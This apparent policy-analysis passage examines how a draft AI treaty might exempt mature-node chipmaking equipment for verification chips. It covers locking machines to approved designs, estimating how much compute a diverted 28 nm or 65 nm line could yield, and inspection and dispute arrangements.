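The exemption depends on how the treaty defines the equipment. The draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as anything used to make, test or package AI chips, and leaves the full list to an annex. Some of the tools fabs use to make AI processors could also make a 65 nm chip, including etching and cleaning tools and the dry scanners used for many of the coarser layers. If the annex included those tools, the United States and China could each veto the other's purchase of a dry scanner for verification chips.

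### Locking machines to one design

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a fab could be allowed suitable equipment if the machines were locked to the approved verification chip. A representative of the treaty body would have to authorise any other design. They mention this only as a possibility and don't explain how the lock would work.

A lock would be easiest to add to the machine that writes the masks. That machine receives the layout as a digital file, so it could check for the treaty body's cryptographic signature before starting. A lock would be harder to add to the scanner, which receives a finished mask. The scanner can read a mask's identification code but doesn't normally check every shape on it. Inspectors would need to compare each mask with the approved design, seal the mask and make sure nobody substituted another.

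Locks on etching tools and implanters would achieve less. These machines follow settings for gas, temperature or dose, and do not store the circuit pattern. A lock could fix the settings, but a saboteur might still change the material or tamper with the sensor that measures the dose. The lock also needs a processor that both sides trust, which is what the verification chip was meant to provide. People watching the production line would probably still matter more than the lock.

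A normal commercial fab could not accept permanently locked machines, because the example order would use less than 1% of a mid-sized fab's annual capacity. The parties could instead build a small dedicated line or lock part of a larger fab for a few weeks each year. A dedicated line would be easier to inspect but expensive for the number of chips it made.

### What could leak through a mature-node exemption

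An exemption has to let the parties make verification chips without helping them secretly produce many AI chips. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip it began using in 2015, gives a rough idea of what a mature-node production line could make. It was a 28 nm chip of at most 331 mm² that could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia AI chip. They multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824 trillion. The TPU scores 736 trillion (92 trillion operations per second × 8 bits), or about 0.047 H100-equivalents. At the example chip's defect rate, a 28 nm wafer would yield about 34 working TPUs.

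The draft would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The table compares that limit with the wafers needed for 10 million verification chips. The 65 nm estimate assumes a version of the TPU with half the circuitry, running at 60% of the original speed.

| Process | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers to reach 16 | If a state diverted the whole verification order |
|---|---|---|---|
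| 28 nm | 1.6 | 10 | 1,200 H100-equivalents from 740 wafers |
| 65 nm | 0.15 | 105 | 640 H100-equivalents from 4,200 wafers |

These totals overstate how useful the chips would be. Google designed the TPU to run finished models, not train them, and its memory supplied data at about 1% of the H100's rate. Still, even a small mature-node line could nominally exceed the draft's limit, so an exemption should cap the number of wafers as well as specify the node.

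For most cheats, this would be a poor way to get computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, including at least hundreds of thousands with no known owner. Hiding some of these existing chips would usually be easier than designing an inefficient chip and diverting a monitored fab to make it. But the risk grows if AI developers learn to do more with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fab controls to weaken as violations require less computing power, although they think hidden data centres would become a problem first.

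A cheat could also move the equipment. A dry scanner bought for verification chips could print the coarser layers of AI processors, but one or two more would make little difference to China, which already has many. An immersion scanner is a greater concern because the 28 nm order would keep it busy for only about five days, leaving the rest of the year for advanced chips. Spare parts for immersion scanners raise the same problem.

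A 65 nm exemption is therefore compatible with strict controls on AI chip production if it covers only a small, monitored line in countries that already make chips. Extending it to countries without fabs would undermine those controls by giving inspectors more countries to watch.

The exemption could name each fab and tool, set an annual wafer limit and allow new parts only to replace worn ones. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chipmaking equipment and inspecting it at random to check that it is still on the approved line. The paperwork could start from BIS's arrangement for Wuhan Xinxin, which includes notice before each shipment and annual confirmation of use.

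Treaty members would still have to decide what happens if one of them accuses another of cheating. If the United States could stop all shipments of parts at once, it could threaten China's supply of verification chips during an unrelated dispute, but if it could never stop them, a cheating fab would keep receiving parts. The parties could reduce this problem by delivering the tools, a reserve of parts and enough materials for the first production run before the limits on AI take effect. Later deliveries could continue for a fixed period during a dispute, giving inspectors time to examine the fab before anyone stopped its supplies.
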